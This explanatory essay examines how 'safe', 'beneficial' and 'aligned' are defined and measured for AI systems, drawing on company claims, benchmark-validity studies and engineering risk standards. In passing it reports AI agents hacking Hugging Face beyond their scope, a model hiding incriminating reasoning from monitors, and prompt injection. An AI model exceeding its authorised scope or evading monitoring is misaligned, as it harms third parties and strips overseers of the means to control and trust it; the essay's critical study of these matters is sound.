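# Defining "safe", "beneficial" and "aligned" for AI systems

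## The three words and what a definition must fix

The words "safe", "beneficial" and "aligned" recur in arguments about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is good as well as capable. Roughly, a safe system does no unacceptable harm, a beneficial one leaves people better off, and an aligned one does what somebody wants of it, or would want on reflection. Companies use these words in product announcements, and lawmakers have begun to use them in statutes. But these rough meanings don't specify who must not be harmed, what earlier time "better off" is measured against, or whose wants count. Two people can therefore agree that a system is safe while having in mind tests that would give opposite results.

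### Three recent claims

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when the company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The evidence is how the two models respond to difficult requests, some from real use and others written by human testers to provoke bad answers. OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better without refusing more of the harmless ones. The overview does not state how often Astra still answers unsafely, how much harm such an answer might do, or what rate would be low enough to call a model safe. It also describes two changes that could make Astra more dangerous when something goes wrong, even if its answers are safer. Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the level of hacking ability that the company labels Critical, and it is harder to monitor than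 Sol because it is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning.

The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, makes a bolder claim, this time about alignment, calling Astra "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world". *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* (Campbell, 2026) attributes the superlative to the company. The support for it in the safety overview is again a comparison with Sol. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent, and Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour. The overview does not give the number of flags, and a comparison with Sol cannot show that Astra is the most aligned model in the world. Anthropic, a rival company, has its own "best-aligned model", Mythos Preview, which it judges by its own alignment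 measures. OpenAI evidently has a threshold for alignment as well as a ranking. Later in September it held back the next version, GPT-6.1, because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), an article on the newer GPT-6.2. But readers could not have worked out that threshold from the launch announcement.

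The claim about benefit is broader still. OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), the tax return in which American non-profits describe their mission each year, gives its mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reviewed the filings back to 2016 and found that the previous version also called for AI that "safely benefits humanity", free of any need to make a profit, with the benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible".

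The phrase about distribution came closest to a criterion in the old text, since one could at least ask how evenly the gains had been shared. "All of humanity" could mean that every person gains or only that the gains outweigh the losses, though it sounds more demanding than the old phrase. OpenAI said it had changed the wording to serve the same goal. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, argues that outsiders will find it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if the mission doesn't mention it.

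### Models, proxies and constructs

Separating the model from the system around it removes some of the confusion. A model is the trained network alone. A deployed system also includes the model's tools and permissions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and any monitoring the company runs. In its assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found the model somewhat less robust than its predecessor against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. With Anthropic's safeguards in place, the gap closed. By this measure, whether "Opus 4.8 is less safe" is true depends on whether the speaker means the model or the deployed system.

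OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies on monitoring and sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls over the whole system.

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which makes it very capable but gives it no particular tendency to be helpful. Many then train it on human feedback. Usually, people compare answers, a second model learns from the comparisons to predict which answer a person would prefer, and the developers adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. That score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that nobody can measure directly, and proxies become less reliable as models are optimised harder against them. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither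 Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimisation against a proxy at first improved results on a more trusted score and then made them worse.

Tests have a similar weakness. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The construct is the property the testers want to measure, and validity is how closely the score tracks it. In OpenAI's Codex simulation, the construct is something like a tendency to act against what the user or the company would allow, and the score is a count of flags. Astra could have halved the count by misbehaving half as often or by misbehaving in ways the flagging procedure misses, and the count alone does not distinguish the two.

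In the blog post *Claude Mythos*, thezvi makes the same complaint about Anthropic's praise for Mythos: the company could perhaps truthfully announce new high scores on its alignment benchmarks, but that would be a different announcement. The post quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who regards evidence of strategic thinking towards unwanted actions as a warning sign and suspects that training removed it only superficially. If he is right, the score rose partly because the developers lost a source of information.

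An operational definition states what observation or calculation decides whether a word applies. "A model is aligned if this monitor flags fewer than one in ten thousand of these coding tasks" is an operational definition, though probably a poor one. Its merit is that people who otherwise disagree can run the test and get the same answer. They still have to argue about the test's validity, which is how well that answer reflects what they meant by "aligned".

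### Who, what, how long and by whose values

Anyone who defines "safe", "beneficial" or "aligned" has to decide who counts, what to measure, over what period, and against which values.

A definition of "safe" must fix whose harm counts, because the injured party is sometimes neither the user nor the developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that take many steps on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. According to an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, quoted by Großmann, one agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope", that the task was impossible otherwise and that its peers were already doing it, and then continued. If "safe" were defined as "does not harm its users", this episode would count as safe.

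It is harder to decide what to measure. Großmann wants the intention, or whatever else the system is supposed to follow, to be fixed before anyone looks at the result. He objects to waiting for harm and then calling whatever caused it misaligned, because intentions can't be observed directly and are easy to reconstruct after the fact, so almost any bad outcome can be called "unintended". "Misaligned" then labels a failure without explaining it. He compares his approach to negligence law, where courts judge an action *ex ante*, by what a person could have known at the time. This approach requires accepting that an aligned system may do harm by accident and that a misaligned one may do none.

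Großmann offers a thought experiment about the horizon, the period over which a definition counts consequences. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. By the intentions and knowledge of the time, this would have looked like good work. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, the system would be misaligned in retrospect under a definition that counts all eventual consequences, and no test in 2000 could have revealed it. A short horizon avoids this result but excludes slow harms, such as a gradual change in what people believe or depend on.

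In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, around five values. NDTV's *OpenAI Rewrites Rulebook, 5 Core Values, Human Intent To Lead New Models* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls the first the foundation. Writing the values down helps, but a tester would still need to know what a model should do when a user clearly intends something that will hurt that user.

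Even narrow technical work involves choices of this kind. Großmann's example is a 2016 project by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who set out to remove gender bias from how software represents words. They deleted the association between "receptionist" and "female" and kept the one between "queen" and "female". Most people would agree with both decisions, but the two associations in the data were of the same general kind, so somebody had to judge that the first was a stereotype and the second was part of the word's meaning.

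"Aligned" raises two more questions because it describes a relation. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, ask which object has to be aligned, and with what. The object might be a model's measurable behaviour, a deployed system in its social surroundings, or the goal that a far more capable future system will pursue. The target it should match might be the developer's intention or an outside moral standard. Jha and colleagues argue that three common pairings of object and target are competing ideals, so work towards one can set back another.

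One of their cases is a recommender, the software that chooses what a website shows next, built to maximise clicks. It may do exactly what its designers wanted while addicting or polarising its audience. It is then aligned when judged as software against its designers' wishes, but not when judged as part of society against a standard such as social cohesion. The European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent", and Jha and colleagues complain that its auditing provisions do not separate the possible meanings. Audits for demographic bias and for a system's ability to copy itself without help would both be alignment audits, but they need entirely different methods.

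### Where the words came from

The worry is older than these terms. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Großmann quotes, warned that people had better make sure "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who expected machines to become more intelligent than humans wrote about "friendly" AI, meaning a machine whose goals would stay good for people even after people could no longer correct it.

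"Alignment" became the dominant term in the mid-2010s. Jha and colleagues find the earliest uses in work from 2014 and 2015, by Soares and Benja Fallenstein and by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and date the noun phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016. These writers had highly advanced future systems in mind. "Beneficial" became prominent in the same years. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter and a research agenda. The letter called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and explained the phrase by adding that AI systems must do what we want them to do, which many people would now call alignment. "AI safety" spread at about the same time as an umbrella term for risks as different as self-driving car crashes and human extinction.

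Chatbots changed the meaning of "alignment" more than any argument did. In 2022 OpenAI researchers described InstructGPT, a language model trained on human feedback. They observed that large language models can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text, and concluded that such models "are not aligned with their users". The word had been used for the goals of a hypothetical superintelligence, and now it also covered the everyday behavior of a product. This broad sense has since reached the general public. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, a local news report from late 2026, describes alignment as the process of making a system behave "in accordance with human values and intent". When a company announces progress on alignment, it may mean that its chatbot follows instructions better, which is weak evidence about the problem that worried people in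 2014.

### Where the words come apart

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a hundred letters that will persuade pensioners to send him their savings, and it writes them well. The chatbot is aligned with its user, because it did what he said and what he meant. It is also unsafe by any definition that counts harm to the pensioners, including the common engineering definition, on which a system is safe when its risk of harm is low enough to accept. A critic could reasonably call the chatbot misaligned with society, but that judges its alignment against society instead of the user.

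Now suppose the company responds with a version that declines every request. It writes no fraudulent letters, but it also helps nobody with a tax form. If safety means that a system's output injures no one, this version is safe but not beneficial. Developers test for this failure, which is why OpenAI reports needless refusals alongside its results on unsafe requests. If the definition also counts harm from a lack of help, the version may not even be safe, because a person who asks it how to treat a burn gets no answer.

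## Why undefined terms prevent progress from being measured

OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol is a claim of progress, and outsiders may reasonably want to check it. One argument holds that they cannot, at least until somebody says what "safer" means. In numbered steps:

1. A claim of progress compares two systems, or one system at two dates.
2. A comparison needs the same measure on both sides.
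3. People can check whether a measure tracks a property only against a statement of that property.
4. "Safe", "beneficial" and "aligned" have no agreed statement.
5. Therefore nobody can check a claim of progress that uses these words.

Few people would dispute that progress is a comparison, but checking a measure may not require stating the property it measures. Scientists have sometimes improved an instrument first and worked out what it measured later. A company can also let others check its claim by publishing a definition, even one they don't accept. The argument therefore applies more narrowly, to people who claim progress without defining their terms.

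### The same measure on both sides

Saying "This model is now safe enough to release" compares the model with a threshold, so both must be on the same scale. People can call a new system safer than an old one without agreeing on a single measure only if the new system does better on every measure anybody proposes. This is probably rare. For example, Astra answered unsafe requests better than Sol but was harder to monitor.

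Keeping a measure the same can be difficult, even with a fixed set of questions. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of their results with those of HELM, a large earlier benchmarking project. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order reverses the other. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten shared benchmarks. On four others it was only 0.25, probably because HELM had shown the models worked examples first and Desai's team had not. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both projects, but a change in the instructions could evidently be mistaken for a change in the models.

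A model can rank first on one safety benchmark and last on one score from another. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and 18 models completed three of the four. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first of the 18 on AgentHarm, which scores how little of a harmful task an agent completes. It came last on the R-Judge score for the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognises as harmless. AgentHarm also counts a harmful task as safe if the agent tries it and fails, so the small model may have come first partly because it failed at harmful tasks it attempted.

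Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the benchmarks covering different behaviours, not to a defect in any of them. The mistake is to treat one benchmark as a measure of "safety" in general. A company that did so could switch from R-Judge to AgentHarm between two releases and report a large improvement without changing its model. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 such benchmarks, concludes that researchers should expect contradictory findings unless they deliberately vary their methods.

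### The safetywashing study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether benchmarks labelled "safety" measure anything beyond general ability. The paper, by a group based mainly at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, uses its title word for the practice of presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

They first needed one number for how capable each model was. They put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of school mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more because its scores were more spread out. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of columns along which the models differed most. This combination,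 the first principal component, captured 70.8% of the variance, so one number per model accounted for most of the differences in the table. If B is the rescaled table and PC₁ is the list of weights, the capabilities score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

Finally, Ren and colleagues scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, then computed the rank correlation between safety and capabilities scores across the models. They express the correlations as percentages and call anything below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

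| Intended property | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Alignment with human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoidance of common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Lack of stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resistance to prompts written to defeat refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
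| Ethical conduct in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP (biosecurity) | −87.5% |

The results for alignment are the most awkward. In Chatbot Arena, people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the answer they prefer. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to 80 conversations, using criteria that imitate human preferences. People prefer answers that are correct and well written, so a more capable model tends to win. If "aligned" means "preferred", a developer can improve alignment just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues found nearly the same correlations with the computing power used in training, 79.8% for MT-Bench and 61.5% for Chatbot Arena.

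*Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* concludes that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with general capability. The figures are dated, since the models tested were from the Llama-3 and Mixtral generation, but the method doesn't depend on which models are used.

### What a high correlation leaves open

A safety benchmark can correlate closely with capability and still measure a kind of safety. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but it is still a measure of feet. Suppose a benchmark counts how often a medical chatbot recommends a fatal dose. More capable models would presumably make this mistake less often, so the correlation would be high, but avoiding the mistake would still protect patients.

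Ren and colleagues sometimes write as if a benchmark that correlates highly with capability must measure capability instead of safety. In their discussion, they are more careful and allow that such a benchmark may also capture a real safety property. They advise safety researchers to work on something else if ordinary progress will improve that property anyway. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good, since one that scored models by tossing a coin would have a correlation near zero.

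The chatbot's better dosing counts as progress in safety if "safe" means a low expected harm, the probability of each harmful event times its severity. It doesn't count under Ren and colleagues' definition of AI safety research as a set of goals that are empirically separable from general advances in capability. So even an accusation of safetywashing depends on how safety is defined. Ren and colleagues also recommend designing benchmarks that don't correlate with capability, but such benchmarks would tend to leave out the accidents that competence prevents.

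One of their examples shows how much a precise definition helps. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance. Researchers often judge calibration by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where lower is better. Take all the answers in which a model has confidence c, and let p be the share that turn out to be right. The average squared gap for this group is

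(p − c)² + p(1 − p).

The Brier score is the sum of two terms. The first is the calibration error, and the second shrinks as the model gets closer to being right every time. A model that is 90% sure and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that is 60% sure and right 60% of the time scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate one gets the better, lower score. Across the language models in the study, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure built from the calibration error alone.

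The algebra shows the fault because "calibrated" has an exact meaning, so anybody can see which part of the score measures it. Nobody can divide an MT-Bench score into alignment and everything else without first defining alignment. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by defining both. It counts a model as honest when its statement matches its own belief, and as accurate when its belief matches the facts. Testers elicit the belief separately and then pressure the model to lie. Larger models turned out to be more accurate but not more honest. A benchmark that checked statements only against the facts would have mixed the two properties.

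### Later tests on newer models

The study by Desai and colleagues comes closest to repeating this work on newer models. They grouped benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, dropped eight because of saturation or formatting problems, and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Capability benchmarks mostly agreed with one another, but safety benchmarks often did not, even when they were supposed to measure the same concept. Many correlations among benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content were close to zero or negative. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative, so more capable models did worse. The overall pattern held for models released before and after October 2024.

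BBQ, a common test of bias, includes a question about a man and a woman who often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. When Desai and colleagues compared rankings, those based on BBQ's accuracy score were closer to rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to rankings from other bias benchmarks. In another analysis, they found that benchmarks agreed more when a language model scored both than when both were presented as measuring the same concept.

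But such correlations depend heavily on which models are in the sample. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless records on R-Judge and refusing harmful tasks on AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. The correlation between recognising harmless records and general knowledge fell from 0.85 among their first nine models to 0.16 among 20. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous tools under pressure, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between its safety score and the models' standing in Chatbot Arena. The percentages in *Safetywashing* therefore describe only the 26 models in its sample, and a developer who wants to know whether a benchmark still tracks capability has to repeat the calculation with current models.

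### How many benchmarks define what they measure

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the best counts of how often researchers define their terms. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language technology, and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then answered 21 questions about each paper.

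Most of the papers, 78.2%, define what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of these definitions to be contested because the phenomenon has many possible definitions or no clear one. They give "harmlessness", a frequent subject of alignment benchmarks, as an example. Only 53.4% of the papers offer evidence that the benchmark is valid, and only 16.0% use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Without such tests or estimates, a reader can't tell a real improvement from luck. The counts involve judgement, and two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out tests that companies run but don't publish at a conference, and many claims about new models come from those tests.

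Most published benchmarks define their terms, but the definitions differ. This supports the premise that the words have no agreed meaning, but the conclusion that progress can't be measured is too strong. If a benchmark defines "harmless" as refusing a listed set of requests, a reader who dislikes that definition can still check whether the score tracks it. The reader can't, however, compare that score with one based on another definition. OpenAI's "most aligned" model and Anthropic's "best-aligned" one may have been judged by different definitions of "aligned".

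A definition also helps a reader see what a test leaves out. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass rate. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and only 14 of those justify the distinction. Readers who understand "safe" as low expected harm can see that a pass rate omits severity, but without a definition they would have no particular reason to object.

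Defining a term doesn't guarantee that there is one thing to measure. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used the psychologist Denny Borsboom's theory that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. The attribute they looked for was a model's tendency to refuse dangerous or forbidden requests. They looked for it in HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that averages several sets of prompts into one score. Three of the four relevant sets were useless for comparing models, because almost every model passed almost every item.

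That left HarmBench, with usable answers from 81 models to 398 prompts. If a single tendency lay behind the answers, one number per model should predict whether the model would pass a given prompt about as well as several numbers could. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers and tried to predict them. Their best method with one number per model had a prediction error of 0.322. The error fell to 0.258 when they used three numbers, one each for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer text and requests to reproduce copyrighted material. Two models could therefore get the same HarmBench score, one partly by protecting copyright and the other by refusing to help with weapons, and a buyer concerned only about help with weapons would learn little from comparing their scores.

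### Measuring before defining

People can often recognise a bad measure without defining what it is supposed to measure. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Wang and colleagues pointed out that a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

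So even without a statement of the property, people can rule out a measure that gets clear cases wrong. Clear cases are less useful for confirming a measure, because many different measures will get them right and then disagree about the rest. They also become less useful as models improve. The three sets of prompts that Stewart and colleagues had to abandon had average pass rates between 92% and 94%. Once nearly every model passes, only harder cases can distinguish between models, and people's intuitions are more likely to differ on those.

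The history of the thermometer is a more serious challenge. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang, describes how people built and improved thermometers for more than two centuries before William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed an absolute scale in 1848. They started with sensations of hot and cold, noticed that the expansion of fluids roughly matched them, and looked for events that always happen at the same temperature, such as the boiling of water. People later used thermometers to correct the sensations they had started with.

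In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without relying on any theory of heat. He checked only whether instruments of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures. Air thermometers were more consistent, so he preferred them. Regnault didn't need to know what temperature was to do this, and AI researchers can perhaps improve their tests before they know exactly what alignment is.

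They can, but Regnault's standard is demanding, and the results from Desai and colleagues suggest that most safety benchmarks would fail it. Benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank models differently. The best exception is over-refusal, the tendency to decline harmless requests. A single trait predicts models' answers on two over-refusal benchmarks almost as well as two separate traits do. This may be partly because over-refusal is one of the narrowest and most clearly stated concepts in the study. Developers also adjust their models until the scores improve, a problem thermometry did not have, so tests that agree today may stop agreeing once companies start training for them.

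Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 that an aligned AI is one that is trying to do what its operator wants. He called this definition extremely imprecise, but expected it to correspond to some sharper concept, which might not become clear until researchers had made significant progress. The history of the thermometer supports this expectation. Researchers still need a way to recognise progress in the meantime, and a provisional definition is enough for that. They can test with it and revise it when it gives absurd results. However, scores from before and after a revision don't form a trend unless somebody retests the old system under the new definition.

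### Whether ordinary use is enough

Most people use "safe" and "aligned" without defining them and understand each other fairly well. Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, relies on this. The paper proposes isolating several superintelligent systems and having them judge each other's proofs that they are aligned. Negozio argues that the ordinary use of "aligned" fixes its meaning in these proofs, that a superintelligence could infer this meaning more reliably than any individual person from the many examples in human writing, audio and video, and that a formal definition might introduce loopholes.

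The worry about loopholes is reasonable, since a developer or a machine can satisfy the wording of a definition and miss its point. But ordinary use only gives examples of what a word applies to, and measuring progress also requires a scale. People know what "tall" means, but they still need a ruler to find out whether a child has grown since last month. The proposal also keeps humans outside the system and leaves the machines to decide which proofs are correct. Even if the machines understood the word perfectly, a person would have no standard for checking their verdict.

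People also use "alignment" to mean different things, from the goals of a future superintelligence to the helpfulness of a chatbot. Negozio considers the possibility that the word has several valid interpretations and proposes accepting a proof of alignment under any of them. Under that rule, the chatbot that writes fraudulent letters to pensioners could pass because it does what its user wants.

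## Safe as an acceptable risk of harm

Engineers who build railways, cars and power stations defined "safe" long before anyone applied the word to chatbots. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems whose failure could hurt people, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises the committees that write such standards, uses nearly the same words, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) calls this the dominant definition, especially in industry, though safety scientists have others.

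To call a system safe under this definition, someone must estimate the risk, decide how much is acceptable for the use in question, and compare the two. The definition doesn't require zero risk, which engineers can rarely achieve.

### The same error rate in two products

A common way to estimate risk is to calculate the expected harm. If p₁ is the probability of one harmful event and s₁ its severity, and so on for n events, the expected harm is

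H = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ.

A system is then safe for a given use if H is no greater than A, the acceptable level for that use. All severities must be in the same unit, such as days of healthy life lost.

Two hypothetical assistants are built on the same model. One suggests recipes, and the other tells nurses how much of a drug to give. Each answers a million questions a day and gets 1 in 10,000 wrong. The consequences in the table are invented but plausible.

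| Per day | Recipe helper | Drug-dosing helper |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 100 |
| Consequences | 99 spoilt meals, 1 case of food poisoning | 90 harmless errors, 9 illnesses, 1 death |
| Healthy days lost | 1 × 3 = 3 | 9 × 10 + 1 × 10,000 = 10,090 |

Few people would object to the recipe helper, but hospitals would be unlikely to keep a dosing helper that killed a patient every day. A benchmark that reported only the error rate would give both the same score.

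Now suppose a pharmacist checks every dose and catches 99 of every 100 harmful mistakes. The daily loss falls to about 101 days and the deaths fall to one every hundred days, although the model hasn't changed. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on the alternative. If nurses working without the helper would make ten times as many fatal mistakes, withdrawing it would lead to more deaths. Someone still has to choose A, because the formula only gives a value for H.

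A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths also adds as much to the sum as one certain death. People who think a disaster is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years need a limit on the size of the worst event as well as on H.

Probabilities are harder to estimate when somebody wants the harm to happen. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, compare this with sending a message over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which lets the receiver detect accidental damage. But a forger can change the message and compute a new checksum to match, so detecting forgery requires a secret key. Similarly, an error rate of 1 in 10,000, measured on ordinary questions, offers little protection against an attacker who keeps trying questions until one causes an error.

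Lin and colleagues therefore reserve "safety" for unintended harm and call resistance to deliberate attack "security". The *International AI Safety Report*, a 2025 evidence review by 96 experts, defines safety more broadly, to include preventing malicious use. The narrower definition helps developers choose the right methods, but some harms don't clearly fit either category. The man who asked a chatbot for letters to defraud pensioners intended the harm, so his case isn't obviously a safety failure. He also didn't attack the system, so it isn't obviously a security failure either. Lin and colleagues could count the case under safety if "unintended" means unintended by the developer, but their definition doesn't specify whose intentions matter.

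### Who sets the acceptable level

There is no universal standard of acceptable risk. Fearnley and Habli describe acceptable risk as a value judgement that varies with the industry and application. In older industries, customers, regulators, insurers, user groups and professional societies shaped these judgements over decades.

Authorities sometimes publish numerical thresholds for acceptable risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, has long treated a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that an industrial activity may impose on a member of the public. It regards a 1 in a million chance per year as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. People can dispute these figures, but because they are published, an operator can't substitute looser ones after an accident.

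An operator can also set out its reasoning in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific context. The practice began in the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago. A safety case for the dosing helper would name the wards and drugs, describe the pharmacist's check, estimate the deaths that would still occur and explain why the hospital should accept them. A critic could challenge any part of this argument.

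AI developers mostly set their own acceptable levels of risk and sometimes don't publish them, as with GPT-6 Astra. The people who would suffer the harm usually have no part in the decision. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, asks "safety for whom?" and recalls a speech that Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, gave around the time of the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain. Harris asked whether a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs does not also face an existential threat.

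An average can hide this kind of harm. If the dosing helper makes all its fatal mistakes with kidney patients, the expected harm per patient might look acceptable across the hospital even though the helper is far too dangerous for kidney patients. A definition with one value of A for everybody would miss this danger. Setting a separate limit for each group is fairer, but testers need enough data on every group, and somebody has to decide which groups to separate.

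### How the list of harms grew

The engineers' definition traditionally covered damage to human health, property and the environment. Damage to health meant death, injury or severe psychological damage such as trauma. Fearnley and Habli argue that people who discuss AI have stretched the word "safety" well beyond this list. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that the meanings of words for harm tend to expand. In the 1970s "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. The word now also covers adults shunning a colleague.

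"Safety" has come to cover new kinds of harm, including injustice and human extinction. Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, treated biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy as relevant to safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, asked the government for an "expansive" definition and included poor working conditions in the AI supply chain among the harms. By contrast, the European Network for AI Safety describes its subject as protecting humanity from uncontrollable AI.

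The word "safe" has also come to cover the risk of milder harms, such as low mood, loneliness and dependence on a chatbot. Qiu and colleagues simulated users talking to character-based chatbots and found that the users' mental state deteriorated in more than 34.4% of cases. Fearnley and Habli present this figure as a finding about participants, but because the users were simulated, it is only weak evidence about what happens to people.

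Fearnley and Habli attribute the widening of "safe" mainly to the technology. A control program in a nuclear power station followed fixed rules in a closed system and had almost no way to addict its operators or spread propaganda. This plausibly explains why the word now covers milder harms. It works less well for extinction, which is a new concern compared with those of safety engineering but, as Lin and colleagues point out, was among the early concerns of AI safety. The evidence in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* consists mostly of quotations from reports and papers, which show that people use the word broadly but not how quickly the broad use spread.

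With the wider list, developers will probably write clearer safety cases because they have to say which harms each case covers, and teams that look at many harms together may notice how they interact. But the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration from the 2023 summit stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Reed Albergotti, a technology journalist, asked readers to imagine that the American agency for preventing workplace injuries also had to prevent discrimination and look after workers who had lost their jobs. Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the expansion is good or bad overall, but they warn that the word "safety" could become too broad to use.

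Every harm added to the list also makes the expected harm harder to calculate. There is no agreed way to weigh a biased hiring decision against a broken leg. Extinction causes a different problem because it is so severe that it can outweigh all the other harms. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people adds 8,000 expected deaths, compared with 365 a year from the unchecked dosing helper. If the true chance is one in a billion, it adds only eight. Whether the system counts as safe then depends mostly on a probability too small for any ordinary test to measure.

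### Whether all harm should count

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) think the broad list is right, but they are defining a field of research rather than a property of a system. Under their "Safety Conception", a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. Work on biased software, leaked private data and engineered pandemics would all belong to one field. They recommend that companies merge their "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that researchers on both kinds of harm publish in the same places.

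Critics of limiting AI safety to catastrophes caused by future systems argue that much of the field's central research has no special connection to catastrophe. Training on human feedback and inspecting a network's internal workings can help with almost any harm. They also argue that catastrophic and other harms have overlapping causes. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both.

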